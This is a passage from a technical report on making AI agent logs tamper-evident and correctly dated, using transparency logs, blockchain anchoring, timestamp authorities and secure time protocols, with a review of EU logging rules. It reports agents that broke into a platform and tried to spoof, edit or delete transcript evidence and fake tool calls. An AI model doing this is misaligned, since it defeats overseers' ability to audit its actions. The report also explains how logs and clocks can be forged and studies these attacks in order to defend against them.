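Anyone with the transparency service's public key can check the receipt offline. A companion standard, *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines compact encodings for inclusion and consistency proofs.

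Birkholz and colleagues require inclusion proofs but leave consistency proofs optional, so a receipt doesn't protect its holder against a second version of the log. An auditor who sees only one version has nothing to compare it with, although they argue that any auditor with access to the log can easily find an inconsistency. A company choosing a service built to these requirements should ask whether it offers consistency proofs and who cosigns its checkpoints.

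By late November 2026, the IETF working group's document list, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, showed the architecture as a Proposed Standard and a standard interface for using such services as awaiting publication. It also included 39 related drafts, 15 of which mentioned agents in their titles. Those 15 were individual proposals that the working group hadn't adopted, and one was a notice that its author had abandoned the project.

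Some of the drafts divide the work sensibly. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) has the company that operates the agent sign the records and an independent custodian run the log. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) proposes registering hash-chained records with a transparency service to expose second versions of a chain and records missing from its end. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) covers decisions made before an agent acts, such as the grant in A#17. An independent log can't reveal an action that nobody submitted, so the company still needs a second writer.

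A Merkle tree alone does not protect against the log's operator. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that signs each tool request, checks it before execution and records it in a Merkle tree. In the paper's tests, the system rejected more than 98.7% of requests that were expired, malformed, replayed or against policy. That figure measures the checks made before a request reaches the log. The threat model excludes insiders, malicious verification servers and compromised auditors, so the tests don't cover an operator who keeps two logs.

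### Waiting for a record to enter the log

In the original Certificate Transparency design, a log can return a signed promise to add a certificate within a set period, usually 24 hours, so that the site owner can start using the certificate immediately. Until the log adds the certificate, nobody can get an inclusion proof for it.

This would work poorly for dangerous agent actions. The approval service might receive a promise for A#17 at 14:00:20, and the database would delete the table six seconds later. The operator would then have most of a day to decide whether to leave the grant out of the log. If the operator left it out, the signed promise would be evidence of misconduct, but only if the approval service had kept the promise and checked the log after the deadline.

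SCITT's receipts avoid the problem because the service issues them after adding the record. Before deleting the table, the company could make the database wait for a receipt for A#17 and a cosigned checkpoint that covers it. The delay would be small for such an action if each cosigner answers within a second. For harmless actions, a promise to add the record is good enough, as long as someone later checks that the operator kept it.

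### The Agent Flight Recorder

Outside evidence is needed partly because agents themselves may try to tamper with records. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites METR and Redwood Research's investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete evidence in transcripts, and a few successful demonstrations of faked tool calls. Brömme argues that evidence about agents shouldn't depend only on records they can influence. Anchoring would have protected only the records that the system captured and anchored before the tampering.

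*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler and colleagues, September 2026) is the most thoroughly tested design of this kind for agents that this report describes. It puts its roots on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, so that all readers can find the same roots.

For each tool call, the recorder stores the action the model proposed, the automatic checks, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also stores what the agent had read, which software versions it used and who delegated the work. It leaves out the model's reasoning, which may be confidential and varies from one model to the next. The recorder then protects these events in four steps:

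1. It adds each event to a hash chain.
2. After every 100 events, it builds a Merkle tree with root M_t.
3. It links this root to the previous batch: R_t = H(M_t || R_(t-1)).
4. It sends R_t to a small program on the blockchain, which also stores the batch number, the sender's address, the time and a hash of the previous linked root.

To check an event, a reader follows its inclusion proof to the batch's root, compares the linked root with the one on the blockchain, and checks the links between batches. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next batch no longer links to anything. If the same sender publishes two roots for one batch number, readers accept the earlier root and treat the later one as evidence of misconduct.

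In the tampering test described in the first section, the researchers also measured what the later layers caught:

| Attack | Hash chain only | With Merkle batches | With blockchain anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forking the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone did not detect changes to the final event, as the first section explained. The Merkle batches do, because the tree includes a hash of every event in the batch. But the test log's 10,000 events fill exactly 100 batches, so the final event was always in a finished batch. In a log of 10,050 events, the last 50 would not yet be in one. The results in the middle column also depend on the intruder not altering the stored tree. An intruder who controls the machine can recompute an unanchored tree as easily as a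 hash chain.

For the fork test, the researchers anchored one version of the log, recorded a second version separately and compared its roots with the anchored ones. Every forked batch had a different root, as it must if the hash function works. The result shows that the software compares the roots correctly, but not that real readers would make the comparison.

Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a company can detect the loss of its newest records after a break-in only if it keeps a copy on another machine. Otherwise, an intruder can delete everything recorded since the last anchor without being noticed. If the company loses the contents of older events, the blockchain can prove only that they existed.

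The median time per event was 48 microseconds with the hash chain and stayed the same when the later layers were added, compared with 20 for plain JSON logging. One event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to finish a batch and sign a blockchain transaction, but a production system could do this in the background. Each event took up 512 bytes instead of 272. When the researchers replayed 38 events from five real coding tasks, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event.

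The cost of anchoring depends on the blockchain. The researchers measured the computation used by 100 anchoring transactions on a test network, then estimated the fees on Ethereum and on a layer-2 chain, which handles transactions more cheaply and settles them on Ethereum. They assumed an ether price of $2,500 and one event per second.

| Events per batch | Time to fill a batch | Layer-2 cost per 100,000 events | Ethereum cost per 100,000 events |
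|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

Fees and prices change, so these figures are rough, but layer-2 anchoring would be a minor expense for most companies even at ten times the cost. The time to fill a batch is a bigger concern. An agent that makes one tool call every ten seconds would need nearly 17 minutes to fill a batch of 100. An intruder could rewrite all four records in the table-deletion example while they waited in the same unfinished batch. Brömme suggests anchoring dangerous actions immediately and routine ones in periodic batches, which would solve this at little extra cost.

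The researchers also planted failures in synthetic logs and searched for them. A plain text search for automatic safety checks returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search of the recorder's labelled fields returned only the relevant one. This helps an investigator, but the benefit comes from the labels and would be the same without cryptography.

The study's main gap is that it doesn't test a timestamp authority or a transparency log, so its comparison with other anchors is based only on argument. Bindschaedler and colleagues conclude that only their full system let a neutral outsider verify the records, but none of the other four versions they tested had an outside anchor.

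### Whom readers have to trust

That argument is mostly about who could deceive the reader. The company can place its log's latest hash in several places:

| Where the hash goes | Whom the reader has to trust | How the company could still show two histories |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own signed checkpoint | The company | By signing both and keeping the readers apart |
| A cosigned transparency log | Enough of the cosigners | By entering both and hoping nobody searches for the other |
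| A timestamp authority | The authority, its key and its clock | By getting a timestamp for each |
| A public blockchain | The computers that run the chain, and any service the reader uses to look it up | By using two addresses and giving one to each reader |

A timestamp authority signs a statement that a hash existed at a certain time, as the next section explains. This stops the company from rewriting its log next month and claiming that the new version is old. But the company could get valid timestamps on the same afternoon for both the log it shows the auditor and the different one it shows the insurer. If the authority doesn't publish what it has stamped, neither reader would learn of the other log.

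Even with a blockchain, the reader has to find out which program on it and which sender's address belong to the company, as Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge. They are therefore only partly right that a blockchain is the only option in which the parties don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust. If the company gives its auditor one address and its insurer another, each will find a complete and valid series of roots. The company therefore has to commit to its address somewhere that both will look, for instance in its contracts with them.

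Many layer-2 chains also add a party to trust, a single operator called a sequencer that orders transactions. A sequencer can delay the company's anchors by ignoring its transactions, although the company can often submit them through Ethereum instead. The company could also delay its own anchors to gain time to change the log, so someone needs to check that they arrive on schedule.

An anchor shows that a record existed by a certain time, but not the order of events within a batch or between agents. Brömme points out that the order on a blockchain may depend on fees, batching and network delays. If the approval service and the harness anchored their records separately, H#42 could appear before A#17 even though the grant came first. The hash links described in the previous section are therefore still necessary.

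Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Where two organisations have already agreed on an auditor, they accept that a transparency log or timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler. They would reserve the blockchain for disputes between parties who never agreed on a neutral third party. Their advice is reasonable and suggests that few companies need a blockchain. The company in the example could name a log and its cosigners in its existing contract with its insurer. A blockchain is easier to justify for an agent that deals with strangers' agents.

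### Deleting personal data from a log that only grows

If H#41 contains a customer's name, the customer may have a legal right to have it erased. The company can't remove a record from a Merkle tree without changing the root, and nobody can erase data that a public blockchain has already copied to thousands of computers. The company can instead keep only hashes in the log and store the contents elsewhere, where it can delete them. This works here as it does for signed records, because inclusion and consistency proofs use only the deleted record's hash.

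Crosby and Wallach also show how to prove that a purge removed only permitted records. A flag on each record shows whether the company must keep it. Each higher point in the tree is flagged if anything below it is, and the hashes cover the flags. The operator can replace an unflagged part of the tree with a single hash, and an auditor can confirm that no replaced part was flagged. A company could use this to discard records of web searches after a month and keep records of deletions for years. The emitter has to set the flag correctly when it writes the record.

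A hash can still disclose personal data. If a record contains only "delete customer 4412", anyone who guesses the wording can hash it with every customer number and look for a match. The emitter can prevent this by adding a long random value to the contents before hashing them, and deleting that value along with the contents.

Encryption offers another way to erase data, because destroying the key makes every copy of the contents unreadable. The Flight Recorder encrypts each event under its own key, so the company can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand and keep the rest private. It derives the keys in two steps:

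- K_t = HKDF(master, batch t)
- k_(t,i) = HKDF(K_t, event i)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys from a secret. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that destroying an event's key k_(t,i) isn't enough, because anyone with the batch key K_t can compute it again. The formula also lets anyone with the master secret recompute K_t, so to erase one customer's data, the company would have to re-encrypt everything it wanted to keep and then destroy the master secret. It would be simpler to give each customer's data an independent random key that the company can delete separately.

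The researchers don't claim that destroying keys satisfies European data protection law. That depends partly on whether the remaining information can still be used to identify a person. Their log keeps the tool's name, the time and the recorder's identity readable, and these might be enough to identify the customer when combined with other sources.

Sello puts more at risk because it publishes the encrypted receipts themselves. Anyone may have copied them from the public log, and if someone breaks the encryption in twenty years, those copies become readable even if the owner has destroyed the decryption key. A large quantum computer could break Sello's encryption, so the risk is serious for medical or financial records. Publishing only hashes of randomised contents avoids this risk, but the owner then has to get the receipts another way.

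Even bare hashes can reveal how active an agent is. If the Flight Recorder publishes a root after every 100 events, a competitor who watches the blockchain can count the company's tool calls to within 100. Publishing at fixed times would hide the count and make a late or missing anchor easier to notice.

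## How can records be dated when clocks may be wrong or under attack?

Suppose the approval service in the table-deletion example grants the request at 14:00:40, 14 seconds after the database has deleted the table. Its clock is 30 seconds slow, so it records the time of its grant, A#17, as 14:00:10. An auditor who sorts the records by time finds the request at 14:00:00, the grant at 14:00:10 and the deletion at 14:00:26, so the deletion appears to have been approved in advance. The signature on A#17 doesn't expose the error, because it is valid for whatever time the service wrote.

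If the harness's delete command had to contain the hash of A#17, the auditor could show that A#17 came first without relying on any clocks. But hash links don't give dates, and many pairs of records have no link between them.

### How far apart two timestamps must be

Suppose every clock stays within ε seconds of the true time. The writer of a record stamped s then wrote it between s − ε and s + ε. Record a certainly came before record b only if the latest possible time for a is earlier than the earliest possible time for b:

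s_a + ε < s_b − ε, which is the same as s_b − s_a > 2ε

Two timestamps show which record came first only if they differ by more than twice the largest clock error. Otherwise, the auditor should treat the records as unordered.

In the original version of the example, A#17 and the database's record of the deletion, D#903, have timestamps 6 seconds apart. Those timestamps show which came first only if both clocks are off by less than 3 seconds. The timestamps of D#903 and the harness's command, H#42, are one second apart, so both clocks must be off by less than half a second to show the order of those two.

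A company choosing its clocks in advance should aim for twice that accuracy. If two events are 6 seconds apart and each clock may be wrong by up to ε seconds, their timestamps could be only 6 − 2ε seconds apart, and the auditor can prove the order only if that gap is more than 2ε. Timestamps will be in the right order if errors are under 3 seconds, but the auditor can always prove the order only if errors are under 1.5 seconds.

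In the version with the late approval, the timestamps are 16 seconds apart, which would be convincing if the clocks were accurate to within 8 seconds. The auditor therefore needs evidence of the clocks' accuracy, and heartbeats can provide some if the approval service sends them. If heartbeats normally arrive within 3 seconds and one arrives 30 seconds after its own timestamp, either the service's clock was slow or the heartbeat was delayed.

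Some databases wait to allow for clock uncertainty. *SoK* (Nasrullah and Anwar, 2025), a survey of attacks on timekeeping, describes how Google's Spanner spaces transactions by at least the uncertainty in its clock. The database in the example could similarly delay the deletion until its clock is more than 2ε past the time on the grant. If ε were 5 seconds, it would delete the table just after 14:00:30, about four seconds later than before. The drawback is that an intruder who makes the clocks less reliable also slows the database down.

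### What else a wrong clock breaks

| What depends on the clock | Example of an error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring rules that match records by time | The approval clock is 30 seconds slow, and a rule looks for a grant in the 30 seconds before each deletion | An alarm about a deletion that the service properly approved |
| Expiry of approvals and credentials | Grants expire after 5 minutes, but the database's clock is 10 minutes slow | The database accepts grants up to 15 minutes old |
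| Replay windows | A verifier accepts messages dated within 300 seconds of its own clock, which is an hour slow | The verifier accepts an hour-old copy and rejects new messages |
| Retention periods | The clock of a clean-up program is a year fast | The program deletes records a year early |

*Attacking the Network Time Protocol* (Malhotra, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) estimates how far an attacker would have to move a clock to defeat various protections. A few minutes is enough against Kerberos, a widely used login system, and against online services that require a recent timestamp on each request. Making a computer accept an old web certificate can take a shift of years.

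They also describe an attack that moves a clock in both directions. A program that checks internet routing data remembers the number of the latest signed list it has seen. The attacker moves the program's clock forward so that it discards this number as out of date, then moves the clock back so that it accepts an older list. The same attack might work on Kodathala's authorisation gateway, which deletes used nonces once their time window has closed. An attacker who moved the gateway's clock past the end of the window and back could replay a message. A sequence number that never expires would prevent this.

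In Jamshidi and colleagues' system, which signs tool requests, the chance of a successful replay is at most ε/T, where ε is the timing uncertainty and T is how long a request stays valid. With 3 seconds of uncertainty, this is 1% for a 300-second window and 10% for a 30-second one, so shorter windows need better clocks. The formula covers only ordinary drift and delay and gives no protection against an attacker who can set the clock.

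Clocks also fail without an attacker. In November 2012, according to Malhotra and colleagues, the clocks on two important US Navy time servers jumped back about 12 years. This caused outages in login servers, telephone exchanges and routers that relied on them.

### How attackers move a clock

The easiest way to misdate a record is to take control of the machine and change its clock. Nasrullah and Anwar describe a person who sets a device's clock back before signing a contract, so that the signature seems to predate clauses the person now regrets. An administrator of the approval service could do the same to backdate a late grant.

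A careful intruder can alter a machine's clock without causing an obvious jump. *Breaking Precision Time* (2025) examines attacks on a protocol for very accurate clock synchronisation. In these attacks, an intruder on the machine adds a constant error to its time measurements, but the machine still appears to be correctly synchronised. Checks on network messages don't detect the attack because the messages are genuine.

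An attacker on the network can target the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which most computers use to correct their clocks. The client notes the time T1 when it sends a query, the server notes T2 when the query arrives and T3 when it replies, and the client notes T4 when the reply arrives. The client then calculates how far its clock is behind the server's:

θ = ((T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)) / 2

This assumes that the query and the reply take equally long. If an attacker delays only the reply by 60 seconds, without changing its contents, T4 rises by 60 and θ falls by 30, so the client sets a correct clock back by 30 seconds.

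An attacker can forge time messages that aren't authenticated. Malhotra and colleagues showed that an attacker on the route between client and server could shift the client's clock by hours or even years by exploiting how NTP behaves at startup. They also found that an attacker elsewhere on the internet could stop clients from updating their clocks by forging a server's instruction to stop sending queries. Developers fixed the simplest version of this second attack in 2015. NTP supported authentication at the time, but few people used it, and NIST sent out keys for its servers by post or fax.

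A server can also be wrong or dishonest. When Malhotra and colleagues scanned for NTP servers in April 2015, about 10 million addresses answered, and 1.7 million of them were at least 10 seconds off. The researchers thought most of these servers harmed only themselves, because NTP is normally good at ignoring bad sources. The scan is too old to show how common bad servers are today.

*Cleaning the NTP Pool* (2026) reports that volunteers run the servers in the NTP Pool, which many Linux devices use to set their clocks, and that anyone with an email address can register one. Nasrullah and Anwar warn that a few malicious servers in the pool could disrupt timekeeping across a continent.

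### Where an agent gets the time

Agents use the date to decide, for example, whether a credential has expired or a ban on software changes has ended. Li and colleagues compared coding agents with operating systems and found that none of the agents they examined had a time source that the agent couldn't set. The date reaches the model as text, in its instructions or in the output of a tool.

In a test of whether a forged date changes agents' decisions, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI ran in isolated containers, all with the model gpt-6.1-sol. The forged date was in a note, and the agents had two tasks, one about renewing a certificate and one about a change freeze. Each agent did each task five times. The forged date changed no decision in the 30 runs, because the agents checked the system clock with the `date` command.

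A forged time from a tool was much more effective. The agents accepted it in all 15 runs. In 15 control runs where the tool gave the true time, they used the correct date. An agent without access to a command line would have no second source to check the time against.

The result for notes is reassuring, but thirty runs without a failure are statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11%, and the study used only one model. The system clock was also correct, so the tests don't show what would happen if an intruder had changed it. Li and colleagues point out that the model avoided errors because it habitually checked the clock, not because the harness had a safeguard. They recommend that the harness make time-dependent checks itself and supply the time through a channel the model can't override.

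The timestamps in the agents' transcripts followed the system clock in all 15 runs where the researchers checked them. A false time in a tool result can therefore mislead the agent without misdating its records. However, an agent that can rewrite its transcript can still change the timestamps.

### Clocks that only count forwards

A monotonic clock counts the time since a machine started, and resetting the date doesn't affect it. It is the right choice for measuring durations, such as the wait for a heartbeat or the five minutes before a grant expires.

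A monotonic clock can also reveal changes to the ordinary clock if each record includes both readings. Suppose the approval service writes A#16 when the ordinary clock reads 13:59:40 and the monotonic clock reads 5,000 seconds. It writes A#17 when they read 14:00:10 and 5,060 seconds. The monotonic clock has advanced 60 seconds and the ordinary clock only 30, so someone or something set the ordinary clock back by 30 seconds between the two records.

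Monotonic readings from different machines can't be compared, and the count resets when a machine reboots. On Linux, the usual monotonic clock also follows gradual NTP corrections, so this check could miss a slow shift. An intruder with full control of the machine can falsify both readings.

### Authenticating the time server

*Network Time Security for the Network Time Protocol* (Franke, Sibold and colleagues; RFC 8915, a Proposed Standard) specifies how clients can authenticate NTP servers. In Network Time Security (NTS), the client first connects to the server over TLS, checks its certificate and agrees on keys. The client and server then use those keys to authenticate their NTP messages, so an attacker on the network can no longer forge a reply.

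The messages also have to be fresh. Malhotra and Goldberg (2016), in *Attacking NTP's Authenticated Broadcast Mode*, found that an attacker could keep a client stuck at one time indefinitely by replaying authenticated broadcasts. NTS protects only the mode in which the client sends a request and the server replies, and the client includes a new random value in each request to prevent replays.

NTS can't stop an attacker from delaying a genuine reply, and the IETF lists delay attacks among the standard's security considerations. The client can limit the resulting error by rejecting slow replies, as *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* (2024) explains. If the round trip takes δ seconds, not counting the server's processing time, delay can make θ wrong by at most δ/2. A client that rejects round trips of more than one second therefore limits this error to half a second. An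 attacker can still delay every reply until the client rejects them all, after which its clock drifts uncorrected. The emitter should report in its heartbeats when this happens.

### Outvoting bad servers

NTS authenticates the server that sent a reply but doesn't check whether that server's time is correct. Perry, Rozen-Schiff and Schapira warn that NTP remains highly vulnerable to malicious time servers even with authentication.

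Chronos, a design for NTP clients, queries a random sample of servers from a larger pool, discards the highest third and lowest third of the answers, and averages the rest if they are close to each other and to the client's own clock. If four of twelve sampled servers gave a time 30 seconds slow, Chronos would discard all four answers. If its samples repeatedly fail the checks, it queries the whole pool.

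The weak point is how the client builds its pool of servers. *The Impact of DNS Insecurity on Time* (2020) explains that Chronos loses its guarantee if an attacker controls more than two-thirds of them. In the original proposal, the client asked the internet's naming system, DNS, for NTP Pool addresses once an hour for 24 hours, and normally received four each time, or up to 96 in total. An attacker who forged the DNS answers for 17 of those hours could supply 68 of the 96 addresses, which is more than two-thirds. The attacker could succeed sooner by putting more addresses in each answer. *Pitfalls of Provably Secure Systems in Internet The Case of Chronos-NTP* (2020) argues that such an attack is more practical than attacking NTP directly. Nasrullah and Anwar add that Chronos does not account for devices that all the traffic passes through, such as a home router.

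A later version, Khronos, runs as a watchdog beside an ordinary NTP client and requires no changes to the servers. *A Secure Selection and Filtering Mechanism for the Network Time Protocol* (IETF, RFC 9523, 2024) describes it, but the RFC is Informational, not a standard. A company can avoid the DNS problem by choosing its time servers in advance, from several independent organisations, and authenticating them with NTS. If an attacker then redirected the client to another server, that server would fail the certificate check.

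### Roughtime: evidence against a server

With the methods above, a client may be able to ignore a false time, but it can't easily prove to anyone else that a server sent it. Roughtime (Ladd and Dansarie, 2025) produces that proof. Its two aims are to provide approximate secure time even to clients that have no idea what time it is, and to let clients report inconsistencies between servers.

The client sends a random value to the first server, which signs and returns the time, its margin of error and the client's value. The client then hashes this reply with a new random value and sends the result to a second server, which signs it with its own time. This proves that the second server answered after the first, just as hash links prove the order of records.

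Suppose the first server's statement gives 14:00:40 and the second's gives 14:00:10, each with a margin of 3 seconds. These can't both be true, and anyone can check the signatures. The two statements don't show which server was wrong, so the client needs to ask others. If the slow server had answered first, the statements would be consistent with a client that waited 30 seconds between queries. The client should therefore go through all the servers twice, so that the slow one also answers after the accurate one.

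Roughtime isn't precise enough to order most of an agent's actions. McDonald (2026), in *Document Action*, a message to a printing standards group, describes Roughtime's purpose as "good enough" time for checking certificates, to within about 10 seconds. By the rule above, two timestamps with that accuracy would have to be more than 20 seconds apart to be put in order. Roughtime would still be accurate enough to show that the approval clock in the example, which is 30 seconds slow, is wrong.

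In March 2026, the IETF approved Roughtime as an Experimental RFC. At the end of that month, Ladd and Dansarie's latest draft was waiting for the RFC Editor. McDonald, who forwarded the approval notice, noted that cloud and content-delivery networks already use Roughtime widely.

### Time inside trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment usually has to get the time from outside. One source is a counter in the processor that advances at a fixed rate. *TriHaRd* (2025) explains that the operating system can overwrite this counter, and the hypervisor, which runs a computer's virtual machines, can shift or scale the value each one receives. In the first version of Intel's SGX, the operating system handled every reading. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) notes that programs in the second version can read the counter directly,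 but a malicious hypervisor can still change it.

One remedy, *Triad* (2023), has a group of protected programs keep a common time. A program that has been interrupted gets the time from another program or, if that fails, from an outside server. Each program also compares the counter with the time that known instructions take, and shuts down if they differ by more than 5%. That tolerance is loose for dating records, since a clock running 5% slow would lose 3 seconds a minute if nothing corrected it.

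Another system, T3E, takes the time from a separate security chip. The operating system could delay the chip's messages, so T3E limits how many times a program can use each timestamp before getting a new one. A low limit stops honest programs unnecessarily, but raising it allows longer delays. Nasrullah and Anwar also object that T3E and similar services require applications to run inside the protected environment, where an untrusted application could threaten the sensitive code and data.

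For the approval service, trusted hardware is therefore a poor substitute for an outside timestamp.

### Trusted timestamps

Outside timestamps come from the timestamp authorities mentioned in the previous section. Brömme credits Haber and Stornetta with practical methods that made it hard to give a digital document a false date. In their 1991 paper, the client sends only the document's hash, so the authority doesn't see the contents. Each certificate the authority issues includes information from the one before, to prevent it from backdating a document. A false certificate would have to fit between two that other clients already hold.

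RFC 3161, published in 2001, standardises a simpler version without these links. The authority returns a token:

Sign(sk_T, encode(H(r), serial number, time, accuracy, nonce))

Here sk_T is the authority's private key. The optional nonce lets the client check that the reply answers its own request, and the optional accuracy field gives the margin of error. Under RFC 3161, as in the clock-error rule, readers can generally order two tokens only if their times differ by more than the sum of their margins. But an authority can declare that its own tokens can always be ordered by their times.

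The company doesn't need a token for every record, because one for the root of a Merkle tree covers the whole batch.

### Dating a record from both sides

A token gives only the latest time at which someone could have made a record. Including in the record a recent public value that nobody could have predicted establishes the earliest time. This value can be a random number from a public service such as NIST's, which issues a new one every minute, or a block hash from a public blockchain.

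Suppose A#17 includes a random value published at 14:00:00, and the authority's token for it is stamped 14:00:22, with a one-second margin of error. The approval service must have written A#17 between 14:00:00 and 14:00:23, whatever its own clock showed. The database stamped D#903 at 14:00:26, so the grant came before the deletion unless the database's clock was at least 3 seconds fast.

If the service didn't write the grant until 14:00:40, an honest authority might give it a token for 14:00:42. The interval would then run from 14:00:00 to 14:00:43 and include the deletion. The records would no longer appear to prove that the grant was in time, but they wouldn't prove that it was late either, because the service could have written it at 14:00:20 and asked for a token 22 seconds later. The company can avoid this ambiguity by having the database reject any grant without a token.

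A dishonest emitter can't use a random value that doesn't exist yet, but it can widen the interval by using an old one, so readers should reject records whose value is more than a minute or two old. Without the random value, someone could prepare a false episode in advance and present it as having just happened.

When hash links connect the records, one value and one token can date the whole episode. If the harness puts the value in H#41, every later record in the chain must also have been written after 14:00:00. If the database gets a token for D#903 at 14:00:28 with a margin of one second, all four records existed by 14:00:29.

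### When the authority is wrong or dishonest

A dishonest authority can put any time in a token. It could give the late grant a token for 14:00:10, and the signature would still be valid. An honest authority could do the same by accident if an attacker had changed its clock.

A random value sometimes exposes this. If the grant contained a value published at 14:01:00, a token for 14:00:10 would have to be false, because the value had not yet been published. A service working with the dishonest authority would use an older value, so the company needs another safeguard.

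The most practical defence is to get timestamp tokens from two or three independent authorities. An attacker would then have to corrupt all of them to backdate a record, provided that readers require every token. The authorities also need different time sources, or a single false server could give them all the wrong time. Alternatively, an authority can link its tokens by hash, as Haber and Stornetta proposed, and regularly publish the latest hash where many people will keep a copy. The authority then can't backdate a record to before the last publication without contradicting the published hash.

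### Signatures made before a key was revoked

Timestamps also help an auditor decide which signatures to trust after a signing key is stolen. Suppose someone copies the approval service's key at 15:30, and the company discovers this and revokes the key at 16:00. The thief can sign a false grant and write 14:00:20 in it, but can't get a genuine timestamp token dated before 15:30. The real grant, A#17, has a token from 14:00:22, so its signature existed before the theft.

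The token has to cover both the text of the grant and its signature. Otherwise the thief could later sign an unsigned draft that already had a token. The auditor should also use the time of the theft, not the revocation, as the cutoff. Grants with tokens dated between 15:30 and 16:00 could be genuine or false, and if nobody knows when the theft happened, the doubtful period may be much longer.

It is worse if someone steals the authority's own key, because the thief can then backdate tokens. RFC 3161 warns that readers can no longer trust any token signed with that key, including those signed before the theft. It suggests either keeping a log of all the tokens the authority has issued, which could separate the genuine ones from the false, or getting a second token from another authority.

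### Renewing timestamps for long-term storage

If the company must keep A#17 for twenty years, the token may become worthless before then. The authority's certificate will expire, and someone may find a way to forge its signatures or break the hash function.

The company can prevent this by getting a new token while the old one is still secure. If T_1 is the old token, H' a newer hash function and TSA_2 an authority that uses a stronger signature scheme, the new token is:

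T_2 = TSA_2(H'(r || T_1))

T_2 shows that both the record and T_1 existed at the time of the renewal. If someone learns five years later how to forge T_1's type of signature, an auditor can still rely on this T_1, because it existed before anyone could have forged it. The company has to keep the old certificates and the evidence that nobody had revoked them, or the auditor can't check T_1.

The new hash has to cover the record itself as well as the old token. The old token contains only the old hash, and once that hash function is broken, someone might find a different record with the same hash.

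RFC 4998, a 2007 standard for long-term evidence, uses hash trees so that one new token can renew many records. If only the signature scheme is weakening, the company just needs to renew the token. If the hash function is weakening, the company has to read and hash every record again, which could take a long time for a large archive on write-once drives. Either renewal has to happen before the old method fails, because a token obtained later doesn't show that T_1 was genuine.

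## What do laws, standards and existing services require or provide?

Most of the defences described so far are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act will require some AI systems to keep logs, but it contains almost nothing about protecting those logs. Banks and cloud providers face stricter rules, whether or not they use AI.

### The EU AI Act

The central rule is *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify dangerous situations, monitor the system once it is on the market, and let the organisations using it check how it is working. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, the logs must also include the start and end of each use, the database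 searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

Two other articles require organisations to keep these logs for at least six months. Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to the system's provider. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other laws, particularly data protection laws, can change the period.

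Under an EU amending regulation published in July 2026, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as sorting job applications. They apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If regulators count a new model as a significant change, an agent that gets one every few months may not stay exempt for long.

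None of the three articles requires tamper evidence, completeness or accurate clocks. The rule for biometric systems requires logs to include times but sets no limit on their error. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. A regulator might apply this requirement to logs, but it wouldn't protect them from a dishonest operator.

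A plain text file written only by the harness could therefore satisfy Article 12. Zhao similarly objects that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a claim about an agent or who must write them. Article 12 probably wouldn't cover the coding agent in the table-deletion example anyway, because tidying an ordinary company's database isn't a high-risk use.

Under the amended Act, the Commission's AI Office supervises certain systems, including many built on a general-purpose model by the model's own developer or a company in the same corporate group. The Office can order the operators of these systems to retain data, and can fine them for answering its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. But the threat of a fine is much weaker if the operator wrote the only log and nobody can show that it is false.

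*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI systems work together. Many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which these logs don't capture. Richer records would help investigators but would be just as easy to falsify.

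### Stricter rules for cloud providers and banks

European Union rules from October 2024 set requirements for the ordinary computer logs of cloud providers, managed service providers, online marketplaces and several similar businesses. These businesses must back up their logs and protect them from unauthorised changes. They must have redundant logging systems and monitor the availability of those systems independently of the systems being logged. Where appropriate, they must also record when someone starts, stops or pauses a log. As far as feasible, they must synchronise the time sources of all their systems.

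Springlex's *Article 12 Logging* (2024) reproduces the equivalent rules for financial firms. They must protect logs against tampering and deletion, in storage and in transit, and have a way to detect when logging fails. They must also synchronise their clocks to a documented, reliable time source.

A bank's coding agent may therefore face stricter logging rules than a high-risk AI system at a company outside these sectors. Independent monitoring is particularly useful because an intruder who stops the harness's log would also have to feed the monitor false data or disable it. But neither set of rules specifies hash chains, signatures or a maximum clock error. A firm might comply by restricting who can edit its logs, but an outside auditor would then have no way to check whether an administrator had rewritten them.

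### Draft standards for AI logs

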